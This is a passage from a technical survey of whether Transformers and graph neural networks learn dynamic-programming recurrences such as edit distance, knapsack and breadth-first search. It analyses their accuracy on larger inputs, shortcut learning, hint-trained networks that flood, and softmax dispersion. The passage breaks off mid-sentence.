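Dziri and colleagues offered two explanations for the failures. One is that the network matches pieces of computation from its training data. To test this, they counted how often each value in the network's scratchpad, together with the full computation that produced it, appeared in the training scratchpads. Pieces from correctly answered problems appeared there significantly more often than pieces from wrongly answered ones.

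Dziri and colleagues' counting method partly guarantees this result. They searched the training scratchpads for the steps the network wrote, including its mistakes. The training scratchpads contain no mistakes, so a piece with a wrong value has no match. A network that executed the recurrence with occasional errors would produce the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues also acknowledge that, without access to the models' activations, they could only establish a correlation.

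Their analysis of the task itself gives better grounds for suspecting shortcuts. They calculated how much of the uncertainty about an output entry Y disappears when one knows some inputs X:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

In lists of ten numbers, knowing the first number removes 69% of the uncertainty (measured by entropy, H) about whether it belongs to the best choice, and knowing the first three removes 97%. For a number in the middle, knowing it and its two neighbours removes about 80%. A network that looked at only three numbers at a time could therefore get many entries right and still have a low exact match. Consistent with this, the models got the first entry right most often. GPT-3 also often wrote too few entries, which is unsurprising because it was fine-tuned on answers of at most five. An answer with too few entries cannot be an exact match, however well the network computed the cells.

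The other explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose a network applies the same step n times, gets each step wrong with probability ε, and turns a wrong value back into the right one with probability at most c. If s_n is the probability that the value is right after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_{n−1} + c

As n grows, this bound approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, it approaches 9%.

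The inequality holds for any process with a fixed error rate, including a person who knows the algorithm perfectly but sometimes miscopies a digit, so it cannot show that a network has failed to learn the recurrence. How much it matters depends on ε. If ε is one in 100,000, a thousand steps in a row are all correct 99% of the time. Dziri and colleagues may also have raised the error rate by sampling from the most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. Recovering from an error is easier where the recurrence takes a maximum, which can discard a wrong value, as the minimum does in edit distance.

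To find where errors arose, Dziri and colleagues classified each scratchpad value by whether it was correct and whether it followed from the values before it. Almost all early values were correct, but the share with a fully correct history fell towards zero among later values. Values computed correctly from wrong inputs usually outnumbered new mistakes. This pattern would be expected if the network mostly applies the rule correctly, because one mistake can make many later values wrong.

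Another kind of error is harder to reconcile with execution. In the dynamic program, many values were right even though the computation written for them was wrong, so the network must have obtained them another way. The same thing happened when GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size outside its training data. Of its correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one error in the steps. An exact match on the final answer therefore does not show that the steps were right or that the answer depended on them. Testing that dependence would require changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

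### Small Transformers trained from scratch

Feng and colleagues tested their theorem on two dynamic programs, edit distance and longest increasing subsequence. They trained small Transformers from scratch on a million examples per dataset and tested them on 100,000 new ones. They trained some networks on answers only and others to write out the intermediate results first, which were the whole table for edit distance and the best length ending at each position for longest increasing subsequence.

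For edit distance, the two strings had an average length of 12, 16 or 20 letters. An insertion or deletion cost 2 and a substitution cost 3. Some pairs were two random strings, and in the others the second string was a heavily edited copy of the first. The lengths within a pair never differed by more than three letters, so a network could not succeed just by comparing them. The number sequences for the other task had up to 100 entries.

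With chain of thought, three layers were enough for near-perfect accuracy on both tasks at every input size. Networks with three to five layers trained only on answers mostly scored below 60%, and their accuracy fell as the inputs grew. However, this comparison changes two things at once, because chain of thought gives the network both more sequential computation and hundreds of training targets per example instead of one.

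These results show that errors need not accumulate quickly. The table for two 20-letter strings has 400 cells besides the base cases. If every wrong cell made the final answer wrong, 99% accuracy would require no more than about one wrong cell in 40,000. But Feng and colleagues scored only the final number and, except in one test on longer arithmetic problems, tested each network on inputs of the same size as its training data. In that test, networks trained on up to 15 operators still did well with 16 to 18.

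Training on answers alone works much better when the network can repeat its computation. In experiments accompanying their approximation theorem for looped networks, Xu and Sato trained networks on edit distance and longest common subsequence, with a million examples per task and no hints. The second task is to find the length of the longest string obtainable from both inputs by deleting letters. Its dynamic-programming table has the same shape as the one for edit distance. If the two letters match, a cell is the diagonal value plus 1. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values above and to the left. The last column of results is for networks whose scaling depends on the loop number.

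| Task and input size | 12 layers | 10 loops | 50 loops | 100 loops | 100 loops, varied scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subsequence, 60 | 70.0% | 81.8% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Common subsequence, 100 | 39.8% | 45.1% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Edit distance, 40 | 54.2% | 57.9% | 85.4% | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| Edit distance, 60 | 41.4% | 32.6% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 88.3% |

More loops usually helped, as one would expect if the network were working through a table. Two results from the hardest edit-distance task fit that explanation less well: doubling the loops from 50 to 100 gained almost nothing when every loop was identical, and accuracy reached 88.3% only when the loops could differ. The recurrence never changes, so a network that had learned it should not need the loop number to compute a cell, although the number might help it keep track of which cells come next.

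The network reached 93.5% accuracy with 50 loops on common-subsequence problems of size 100. That is too few loops to fill in the table one diagonal per loop, because the table has at least 99 diagonals, even if 100 is the combined length of the two strings. The network might have found a faster exact method or a good approximation, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. The tests also used only problem sizes within the training range.

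### Longer strings than in training

In *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested models on the tasks of Feng and colleagues with inputs longer than those used in training. For edit distance, they trained on strings of up to 30 letters and tested on strings of up to 40. For increasing subsequences, they trained on lists of up to 100 numbers and tested on lists of up to 120. They compared a Transformer that writes a chain of thought with a looped Transformer that outputs only the answer. Both had three layers, which the looped one applied repeatedly.

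Both networks were essentially perfect within the training range. Beyond it, the chain-of-thought network's accuracy dropped significantly and was no longer near-perfect even on strings a third longer, while the looped network was clearly more accurate at every length. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the text each network processes. A longer input adds only a few positions to the looped network's sequence, but a chain of thought for edit distance grows with the product of the two string lengths, so attention has to find cells at distances that never occurred in training.

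Yu and colleagues set the looped network's number of loops from the size of the problem, so the network did not have to determine when to stop. They used one loop per letter of the shorter string for edit distance, and one per ten numbers for increasing subsequences.

They then trained a second looped network to output the matching part of the chain of thought after every loop, which for edit distance is one row of the table. A whole row in one loop may seem too much, because each cell depends on the one to its left. But a row has a parallel form. Let t_k be the cheaper of the two steps into column k from the row above, and let t_0 be the base case. If an insertion costs 1, then

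D(i, j) = min over k ≤ j of ( t_k + j − k )

Attention can search all these candidates at once, so in principle the network can produce exact rows without computing one cell at a time. This second network did even better on long inputs than the looped network trained only on answers. On increasing-subsequence problems with 105 numbers, nearly all its intermediate values were correct. The chain-of-thought network was accurate only in its first few steps.

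Yu and colleagues report that the second network's intermediate tokens stayed more than 90% correct at the longest test lengths. This figure is accuracy per cell. The table for two 40-letter strings has 1,600 cells, so every table could contain an error at that accuracy, and exact match could be zero.

Yu and colleagues also used the looped network to generate chains of thought for the longer problems, then fine-tuned the ordinary chain-of-thought network on them. Accuracy on those lengths improved greatly, but this is not size generalisation, because those lengths were now in the training data. Training the chain-of-thought network on its own chains instead, filtered to keep those with the right final answer, improved accuracy only slightly. Many of those chains reached the right answer through wrong steps.

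### How the format of the steps changes the result

Transformers can sometimes apply a written procedure to inputs longer than those they were trained on, although Dziri's and Yu's chain-of-thought networks failed to. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers from scratch to count from one number to another, so that the input "2 5" leads to the output "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, the network was nearly perfect on sequences of 100.

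The same short procedure produces every token, regardless of the sequence's length. It looks up the two endpoints, reads the latest number, stops if that number is the upper endpoint, and otherwise writes the next one. Zhou and colleagues turned this observation into a conjecture using RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a Transformer can perform. A RASP program can apply a function at every position, or use comparisons to select earlier positions and collect their contents. It cannot contain loops, but text generation acts as a loop because the network runs again for every token. In RASP-L, their restricted version, each line translates into at most one Transformer layer.

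According to the conjecture, a Transformer that solves a task at its training lengths is likely to generalise to longer ones under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to compute the next token correctly at every length, a short RASP-L program must describe that computation, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution.

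Zhou and colleagues could find no short RASP-L program for addition or parity in the usual formats, and Transformers generalised poorly on both. They then redesigned the inputs and scratchpads so that a short program existed, and networks trained on the new formats generalised well. A badly designed scratchpad could also make a task harder, as it did for finding the most frequent item in a list. The conjecture predicts when accuracy will hold up on longer inputs, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights implement the program. They neither expected nor observed perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths.

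The scratchpads of Dziri and colleagues seem poorly suited to generalising to longer lists. They number cells from zero and start with the last, so the scratchpad for a list of five numbers begins with dp[4]. A list of six must begin with dp[5], a label that appears in none of the training scratchpads. In the counting experiment, by contrast, all the numbers could occur in training and only the length of the sequence was new. GPT-3's failure on longer lists is therefore evidence about one way of writing the recurrence, and a format without numbered cells might give a different result.

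*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format for writing out the steps of any algorithm without numbering positions. The network writes each step as a slightly changed copy of the last, much as a Turing machine changes one symbol of its tape at a time. To add 4324 and 139, it copies the problem and replaces the last digit of each number with a letter that marks its place, giving 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j stand for 4 and 9, which add up to 13, so the brackets hold a carry of 1 and a result digit of 3. The next line is 43c+1d(0,63), because 2 + 3 plus the carry is 6. The network drops the digits it has finished with, so the current ones are always next to the plus sign or the bracket, however long the numbers are.

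Hou and colleagues combine the format with a suitable way of handling position, in which some attention heads can read only the nearest few tokens and the others receive no information about position. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, these networks achieved 98% exact match on 100-digit addition. They achieved about 97% when multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. Results on long inputs varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

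Addition involves a small recurrence, since each carry depends on two digits and the previous carry. An exact match of 98% over 100 such steps corresponds to about one error in 5,000 steps that makes the answer wrong. Hou and colleagues also trained networks on randomly generated Turing machines, and the networks predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than in training. That experiment tested one step at a time, and the researchers caution that errors could accumulate over a full run.

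They did not test a dynamic program with a two-dimensional table, where the format would use many tokens. For edit distance, recopying two 64-letter strings and one row of values at each of the 4,096 cells would take roughly 800,000 tokens.

### Storing the table outside the network

Recopying is one way to keep earlier results within reach. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, instead gave small Transformers a table outside the network, along with commands for writing to it and reading from it. Their main task was the knapsack problem. Given items with weights and values, it asks for the highest total value that fits within a weight limit. If P(n, w) is the best value obtainable from the first n items with limit w, then

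P(n, w) = max { P(n−1, w), P(n−1, w − weight of item n) + value of item n }

The second option is available only if item n fits. The networks learned to solve this recursively, writing out each subproblem as it arose. Sung and colleagues compared three ways of managing the text. Plain chain of thought keeps everything. PENCIL, an existing method, deletes a subproblem's steps once it is solved, but has to recompute the answer if the subproblem comes up again. Their own method stores each answer in the external table and reads it back when needed, which turns the recursion into dynamic programming. The scores are for a network with about 3 million weights and room for 512 tokens.

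| Items | Plain chain of thought | Deleting finished steps | Deleting steps, with external table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 92.6% | 95.6% |

Plain chain of thought did badly at least partly because the recursive text did not fit in the 256 tokens available. Its accuracy on four items was 21.2%. The external table made little difference on small problems but helped much more on larger ones. With ten items, a network of 25 million weights scored 97% with the table and 74% without it.

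Sung and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the stored values rather than from shorter text. They trained networks on the same text with the table switched off, so the network had to predict each value it would otherwise have read. Accuracy on ten items was 63.8%, compared with 91.8% when the table worked. Because the table stores and returns values exactly, the network only has to choose the next subproblem, add and compare. High accuracy with the table is therefore evidence that the network can do those operations, not that it can hold a table of its own.

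The benefit of the external table depends on having repeated subproblems to skip. For longest common subsequence, on strings of at most nine letters, both PENCIL and the new method reached 100% accuracy, and the table mainly reduced the amount of training needed. The networks also learned the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which does not repeat work, but the table roughly tripled the time needed to generate an answer and did not consistently improve accuracy.

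All the knapsack tests used between four and ten items, the same range as in training, so they do not measure size generalisation. Sung and colleagues also compared the networks' written steps with the reference solution, token by token. For the network with 3 million weights and the external table, 93.8% of tokens matched with four items. With ten items, only 33.7% matched, although 91.8% of the final answers were right. A low match does not prove that the steps were wrong, because one extra token misaligns all later ones, but it does mean that the network often reached the right answer while writing a different text from the one it was trained to write.

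## Networks trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps

When a network writes its steps as text, as those of Sung and colleagues did, a mismatch with the reference solution is hard to interpret. Graph networks trained on hints predict each intermediate state in a fixed format, so a researcher can compare every step with the algorithm's own. However, recent experiments have produced networks that match every step without executing the recurrence.

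### The CLRS-30 benchmark

Most of this work uses CLRS-30, a set of thirty algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) classes three of them as dynamic programming: matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, and the optimal binary search tree, which arranges sorted keys so that frequent searches are short. The shortest-path algorithms, such as Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall, are classed as graph algorithms but also fill in table cells using a recurrence.

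Matrix chain order asks for the cheapest order in which to multiply a row of matrices. Multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes abc multiplications. For matrices of sizes 10 × 30, 30 × 5 and 5 × 60, starting with the first pair costs 1,500 + 3,000 = 4,500, while starting with the second pair costs 9,000 + 18,000 = 27,000. If matrix i has size p_{i−1} × p_i, the cheapest cost for matrices i to j is

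M(i, j) = min over i ≤ k < j of { M(i, k) + M(k+1, j) + p_{i−1} · p_k · p_j }

The network's answer is the best split point k for each cell or, for shortest paths, a pointer from each node to the previous node on its route. Costs, such as the 4,500, and distances appear only as hints. Veličković and colleagues excluded numerical answers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. Ties go to the item with the lower position, so every input has one right answer.

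The benchmark's score is micro-F1, which pools the entries of all test inputs and does not measure exact match. For pointers, it equals cell accuracy. For yes-or-no entries, it is 2T / (2T + F + M), where T, F and M are the numbers of correct, false and missed yeses, so correct noes do not affect the score.

The original networks were trained on inputs of 16 items and tested on inputs of 64. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) kept the test size but trained on a mixture of sizes up to 16. High scores at the training size do not predict the test result. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found that on one graph task, several designs scored 100% at the training size but 69% to 88% on larger graphs.

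The table gives some of the original scores on 64 items. The second network processes each node separately, without messages between nodes.

| Task | Message-passing network | No messages between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix chain order | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Longest common subsequence | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 62.2% | 69.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 92.0% | 51.3% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.6% |

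Later networks do better, and Ibarz and colleagues alone raised the average over all thirty tasks by more than 20 percentage points. The comparison between the columns is still useful because a network without messages, which can hardly combine values from different cells, did about as well as the others on the three table-filling tasks. Scores at that level are therefore not evidence that a network has learned a recurrence. The same network's 98.6% on breadth-first search reflects the structure of the test graphs. As Mahdavi and colleagues point out, most of the benchmark's random graphs contain each possible edge with probability one half. In such a graph with 64 nodes, almost every node is within two steps of every other, so the search ends before a network has to repeat anything many times.

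### Training on hints

Different algorithms can produce the same answers. Every correct sorting algorithm gives the same output, and breadth-first and depth-first search give the same pointers on any graph without cycles. Hints distinguish such algorithms by their intermediate states. For Bellman–Ford, the hints after each round are every node's current distance, its pointer, and a flag for whether any path has reached it.

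A network in this framework has three parts, called the encoder, the processor and the decoder. One step of Bellman–Ford goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the inputs (the edge lengths and the source) and the current hints into vectors, 128 numbers long in the version of Ibarz and colleagues.
2. The processor runs one round of message passing. A small perceptron computes a message for every pair of nodes, and each node keeps the largest value in each position of the messages it receives. It combines these with its own vector to give a new hidden state.
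3. The decoder predicts the next hints from the hidden states. If a node at distance 7 has a neighbour at distance 4 and the edge between them has length 2, the next hints should give distance 6 and a pointer to that neighbour.
4. The predicted hints and the hidden states go back into the next step. After the last step, the decoder produces the answer.

The training error is the average error on the hints plus the error on the answer. Early in training the predicted hints are poor, and one inaccurate distance can make all later ones worse. Veličković and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted hints with the correct ones half the time during training, a technique called teacher forcing. A network trained this way may come to rely on the correct hints, which are not available in a test. Ibarz and colleagues made training stable enough to do without teacher forcing. Removing it improved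 results considerably on sorting but worsened them on one string-matching task.

Two features of the design matter for judging whether a network executes the algorithm. The original benchmark takes the number of steps from the reference algorithm, so the network does not decide when to stop. The hidden state also passes from step to step alongside the hints, although the hints usually contain everything the algorithm needs, so the network can use it to store information that no hint describes. On most tasks, the original networks' answers scored higher without hints.

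The input encoding can also make a network depend on its training size. The benchmark labels items with evenly spaced positions between 0 and 1. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that was perfect at depth-first search on 16-node graphs and tested it on the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs. These graphs were the same size and kind as before, but their positions ran only from 0 to 0.25, and the network failed. Ibarz and colleagues avoid this dependence by drawing the positions at random and sorting them.

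### Filling a knapsack table and reading it back

CLRS-30 leaves out the knapsack problem because it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The dynamic program is still fast when the capacity (the weight limit) is a small whole number. In *KNARsack*, Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) trained one network to fill the table and another to trace back through it to recover the chosen items. They had found that training a single network to do both was too unstable.

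The first network has one node for each capacity from 0 to C. At each step it receives the weight and value of one item and predicts the next row of the table and, for each cell, whether the best choice includes the item. The recurrence computes a cell from the value directly above it and the value w places to the left of that one, where w is the item's weight. Požgaj and colleagues labelled every pair of nodes with the difference between their capacities, up to a cutoff. Item weights were at most 8, so the labels identify exactly the cell that the recurrence uses. Without the labels, the predicted tables were blurred even at the training size.

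The second network starts at the full capacity and goes through the items in reverse. In one step it looks up whether to take the current item, and in the next it reduces the remaining capacity by the item's weight. This traceback needs the decisions and the weights but not the values. When the researchers included the values, the network did worse on larger problems, even when given a perfect decision table. They conclude that it was using the values to guess the chosen items instead of learning to follow the table.

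Training used at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16. The table below gives exact match on the chosen items. The network in the second column predicts the items directly, without hints. The last two columns use different first networks, and the one in the final column is "homogeneous", a property explained below.

| Items, capacity | No hints | Table, then traceback | Same, homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
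| 16, 16 | 38.5% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 16, 64 | 25.0% | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| 32, 32 | 0% | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| 64, 16 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 61.5% |
| 64, 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of this would not have shown up in micro-F1. With 16 items and a capacity of 64, the network without hints had the highest micro-F1 of the three, at 94%, but the lowest exact match. Sixteen items have an average total weight of 72, so nearly all of them fit, and all 16 fit in about one instance in five. A network that always selected every item would therefore score about as well as the network without hints on both measures.

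Values larger than those in training caused part of the decline. The best total grows with the number of items, and the ordinary network predicted totals that were too low in the later rows of large tables. Požgaj and colleagues also multiplied all item values by ten. The recurrence only adds and compares, so this multiplies every cell by ten and leaves every correct decision unchanged. The ordinary network's micro-F1 on the decisions still fell from 99% to 46% at the training size. The homogeneous network's score did not change, because the researchers had removed the constant terms and normalising steps that would break the property f(αx) = αf(x) for positive α. The design guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that training found the recurrence. However, the same design change also raised exact match on 64 items and capacity 16 from 13.5% to 61.5%.

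Even the homogeneous network solved no problems exactly with 64 items and a capacity of 64. Replacing the learned traceback with a fixed procedure did not help, so the table itself must have contained damaging errors. Adding rows seems to have hurt less than widening them. On the related subset-sum problem, where the goal is to pick numbers that add up to a target, the same method achieved 99% exact match with 64 numbers and a target of 16, but 9% when the target was also 64.

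Exact match on the chosen items is also easier than exact match on the table. The traceback reads one decision per item, so with 16 items and capacities 0 to 16, it reads only 16 of the table's 272 decisions, and errors in the others don't affect the answer. The 90% at the training size therefore does not mean that 90% of the tables were right.

### Matching every hint and still failing

The knapsack networks made some errors at the training size, so a stricter test would start from networks that reproduce every hint. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found such networks for breadth-first search and showed that some fail on larger graphs.

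Breadth-first search can be written as a table with one row per step and one cell per node. Let R(t, v) be 1 if the search has reached node v by step t, and 0 otherwise. The source starts at 1 and every other node at 0. Then

R(t, v) = max { R(t−1, v), R(t−1, u) for every neighbour u of v }

Breadth-first search is Bellman–Ford with all edges of equal length, as Ibarz and colleagues note. Like edit distance, it applies one rule to every cell and may have to do so hundreds of times in a row. But it requires no arithmetic, and the growing values that made knapsack difficult don't arise. A node wrongly marked as reached stays marked and passes the error to its neighbours, whereas the minimum in edit distance can discard a value that is too large. Success on breadth-first search would therefore be little evidence that networks can learn harder recurrences, but failure would be a reason to expect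 trouble with all of them.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The 6,000 training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes. The hint was the row R(t, ·), and each network received its own predicted row back at every step. Each node also received the maximum over its neighbours' encoded marks, so one step of the network could express the rule exactly. Finally, each node received its number of neighbours divided by 8, which the researchers call the degree input and which breadth-first search does not need.

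They tested the networks on two kinds of deep graph. Mazes are sparse, with about two neighbours per node, and the largest were 403 steps deep on average. The other kind is a chain of up to 64 groups, each with 16 nodes that are all joined to one another, and with two edges between consecutive groups. These chains are dense, with about 15 neighbours per node, and the longest were 77 steps deep on average.

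All 23 networks were perfect on the large mazes, so a test of size generalisation that used only mazes would have passed all of them. On the two longest sets of chains, 17 were perfect and six failed, although those six had matched every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On the chains, they were correct at first but then marked nodes as reached before the search could have arrived, which the researchers call a premature flood. One network was exact for the first 15 steps, began marking nodes too early at step 16, and had marked the whole graph by step 17. In the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late.

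The fault could not show up on the training graphs because 99% of them were at most five steps deep. After step five, only 156 of their 61,200 nodes remained to be reached, so almost every correct hint was a row of 1s, which a network that flooded at that point would also produce.

### What caused the flood

The degree input triggered the flooding. In training, it exceeded 1.38 for only 1% of nodes and reached its maximum of 1.88 once. In the chains, it was at least 1.88 for every node. Fixing the input at 1.0 for every node, without changing any weights, made all six networks exact. For the network that normally flooded at step 16, the higher the fixed value, the sooner it flooded. It took 48 steps at 1.6, 4 steps at 2.5 and 2 steps at 3.0. On the mazes, where none had failed, setting the input to 1.9 made all six networks flood.

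The same input also caused errors on shallow graphs. On random graphs with 800 nodes and a depth of about four steps, the 23 networks predicted an average of 58% of pointers correctly. With the input fixed at 1.0, all 23 predicted every pointer correctly.

To find where the flood built up, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset the hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the row of marks. Breadth-first search needs to remember only the marks, so the resets should not harm a network that relies on them. They harmed none of the healthy networks and repaired five of the six faulty ones. The sixth flooded by step five, too early for the resets to prevent it. The hidden state had therefore been carrying something that the algorithm does not use.

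A network might count steps, having learned that all nodes are reached after a certain number, which was true of the training graphs. Alternatively, an unusually high degree input might push the hidden state a little further at each step until the network marks everything. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers held the input at a typical value for the first k steps and then restored the true value. Suppose a network normally floods at step 16 and k is 32. A network that counts steps would already be past 16, so it would flood as soon as the true input returned, at step 33. If the state drifts only under high input, the drift would begin at step 33 and the network would flood at step 48.

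The network in this example flooded at step 40. A criterion fixed in advance classified three of the six networks as drifting, none as counting and three as in between. In the intermediate cases, steps under a typical input also moved the state towards the flood, but more slowly. Another measurement supports this. Nodes that the search has not yet approached receive no information about the source, so their internal score for "reached" should stay low. Instead, it climbed steadily under a high-degree input and at most a fifth as much under a typical input. The experiments do not identify which part of the hidden state moves.

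### Which repairs worked

All 23 networks trained without the degree input were exact on every test set. So were all 23 trained with the input when 200 chains of eight groups were added to the 6,000 training graphs. Adding chains of four groups worked almost as well, with one network making one error on one graph. These chains were no deeper than the deepest original training graphs, so density in the training data mattered more than depth. Coverage of the input range does not fully explain the improvement, because the added graphs had degree inputs only up to about 2.25, yet the networks became exact on graphs with degree inputs up to 4.6.

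Changing the training procedure was less dependable. Training normally traces the error at each step back through all earlier steps, which lets later hints shape the earlier hidden states. When the researchers cut that link, none of 23 networks flooded on the chains. But the three examined more closely did flood when the degree input was high enough, and the difference between 0 and 6 out of 23 is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Starting from random hidden states reduced the number of networks that flooded to one of 23, and another published remedy left five.

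Removing the degree input did not always prevent failure either. When networks without it summed the states of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, the sum itself grew with the number of neighbours, and 15 of 23 networks failed on the chains. The standard networks in SALSA-CLRS, the benchmark by Minder and colleagues, also have no degree input and take a maximum, yet four of the 25 that fitted small graphs well flooded. Each of the four began flooding at a nearly fixed step on both mazes and chains, and the cause is unknown. One began at step 18 on the benchmark's own deepest test set.

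### Answers that appear too early

The flooding networks followed the hints before departing from them, but a network can also make little use of its hints from the start. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort, which places items one at a time in order among those already sorted. Insertion sort is not a dynamic program, but it raises the same question of whether the network follows the algorithm's steps.

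Over 1,000 training updates, the error on the answer fell quickly while the error on the hints barely changed. The researchers then took 64 lists of 16 numbers and applied the answer decoder to the hidden states after every step, though the network normally uses it only at the end. The decoder gave a fully sorted list for 32 of them after four steps and for 52 after ten, while insertion sort itself finished none before step 14.

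The network was therefore not following insertion sort, but early decoding does not show what it did instead. A different method could still be correct for lists of any length. Every node receives messages from every other, so in principle each number could find the largest number below it in one round, which is all that the output pointers require. But the original message-passing network of Veličković and colleagues scored only 19.8% on insertion sort with 64 items, so what it learned did not carry over to lists of that length. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also trained for only 1,000 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark, and the hint error might have fallen with more training.

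They then built a network that must put each node in one of six predefined states after each step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. It needed one more training signal than the researchers had expected, which indicated whether the current number had found its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even of length 16, despite training with hints for every node's state and value.

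### When small inputs are enough

If a network matches all the hints, its answer cannot have formed independently of the intermediate states, as it did in the insertion-sort network. The match also shows that the weights give the right next state in every situation that occurred in training. Whether they do so on larger inputs depends on what the network's update can respond to.

In breadth-first search, the correct update depends on two bits, which record whether the node is already reached and whether any neighbour is. Even small graphs contain all four combinations. If a network's update could depend only on these bits, matching every hint would make it correct on graphs of any size. The six flooding networks matched the same hints, but their updates also depended on the number of neighbours and on a continuous hidden state. Training covered only some of the possible neighbour counts and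 hidden-state values, so the hints did not determine how the networks would behave on the rest.

For edit distance or knapsack, two bits are not enough, because larger tables contain larger numbers. Even a network that fits every cell of every small table might fail on a value that was not in its training data. One way to avoid this is to have fixed code handle the numbers, so that the network learns only a finite set of choices. The sorting network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos partly does this, since it receives the result of each comparison as a single bit and learns only what to do next. Because there are so few possible situations, a researcher can check the learned transitions one by one instead of inferring them from test scores.

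## Why attention loses exactness on larger inputs

The recurrences for edit distance, knapsack and shortest paths all keep only the smallest or largest of several candidates. Standard softmax attention instead takes a weighted average in which every candidate has some weight. On a small input, the average can be close enough to the right value to round correctly, but as the input grows, more candidates share the weight. In matrix chain order, the cell that covers 64 matrices takes the minimum over 63 splits. An edit-distance cell always depends on three neighbours, but attention must first single out those three from all the cells in the table.

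### From an average to a minimum

Let s(w) be the score of candidate w. Attention gives that candidate the weight e^{s(w)/T} / Z_T, where

Z_T = Σ_w e^{s(w)/T}

T is a positive number called the temperature. At a high temperature the weights are nearly equal, and at a low one most of the weight goes to the candidate with the highest score. Attention can approximate a minimum if each candidate's score is the negative of its value.

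Suppose one candidate has the value 6, all the others have the value 8, and T is 0.4. The right candidate's score is then ahead by 2, which is 5T, and its weight among n candidates is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^{−5})

With the same scores, the right candidate gets 94.3% of the attention weight among 10 candidates but only 12.9% among 1,000, because there are more wrong candidates. The weighted average is 6.1 among 10 candidates, which rounds to the right answer of 6, and 7.7 among 1,000, which rounds to 8. To keep a weight of 94.3% among 1,000 candidates, the right one would need a score lead of 9.7T, where T is the temperature. The lead divided by the temperature has to grow roughly as log n, where n is the number of candidates. Feng and colleagues' construction can meet this requirement because it allows different model parameters for each maximum input length.

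*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a Transformer with fixed parameters cannot keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens as the input grows, an effect called dispersion. If the scores of n candidates lie within a range of width R, no candidate's attention weight can exceed e^{R/T} / n, where T is the softmax temperature. This bound goes to zero as n grows. A finite vocabulary keeps the scores within such a range, so every attention weight falls below any chosen threshold once the input is long enough. The theorem applies to attention heads that attend to the whole input, but not to heads that attend only to the nearest few tokens, such as some in Hou and colleagues' addition networks.

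As T approaches zero, the average gives way to selecting the best score. If s* is the best score and g* is the number of candidates that reach it, then T log Z_T approaches s* and Z_T · e^{−s*/T} approaches g*. Mohsenvand illustrates the difference with a map of 49 towns. The candidates are the 47 towns that a route from start to goal might pass through, and each one's score is minus the length of the route through it. At a temperature of two roads, the average length is 7.4 roads, which no route has. At zero temperature, the result is the shortest length, 6 roads, with five towns tied.

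### Attention that takes a maximum

Softmax networks are hard to train at temperatures close to zero because their gradients become unstable. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) removes the temperature by computing attention in the max-plus semiring, where the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. In this arithmetic, a recurrence such as the one for longest paths is a linear function.

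1. It takes the logarithm of each positive input number and subtracts a learned constant. Zero and negative numbers become −∞.
2. It computes three vectors for each position: a query q for what the position is looking for, a key k for what it offers to others, and a value v for its content. Each entry is the largest of several sums of an input number and a weight.
3. It scores position j for position i by the spread of the differences between query and key: S_ij = min(q_i − k_j) − max(q_i − k_j), taken over the entries of the two vectors. For the query (3, 5) and the key (1, 2), the differences are 2 and 3, so the score is −1. The best possible score is 0, when all the differences are equal.
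4. The result for position i is the maximum over j of S_ij + v_j, which the layer converts back to an ordinary number by taking its exponential.

The last step contains no average. If one candidate leads among 10, adding 990 candidates with lower sums leaves the result exactly the same.

Hashemi and colleagues proved that this attention can carry out max-plus dynamic programs. Take any graph without cycles, with N nodes and fixed edge weights w_uv, and the recurrence

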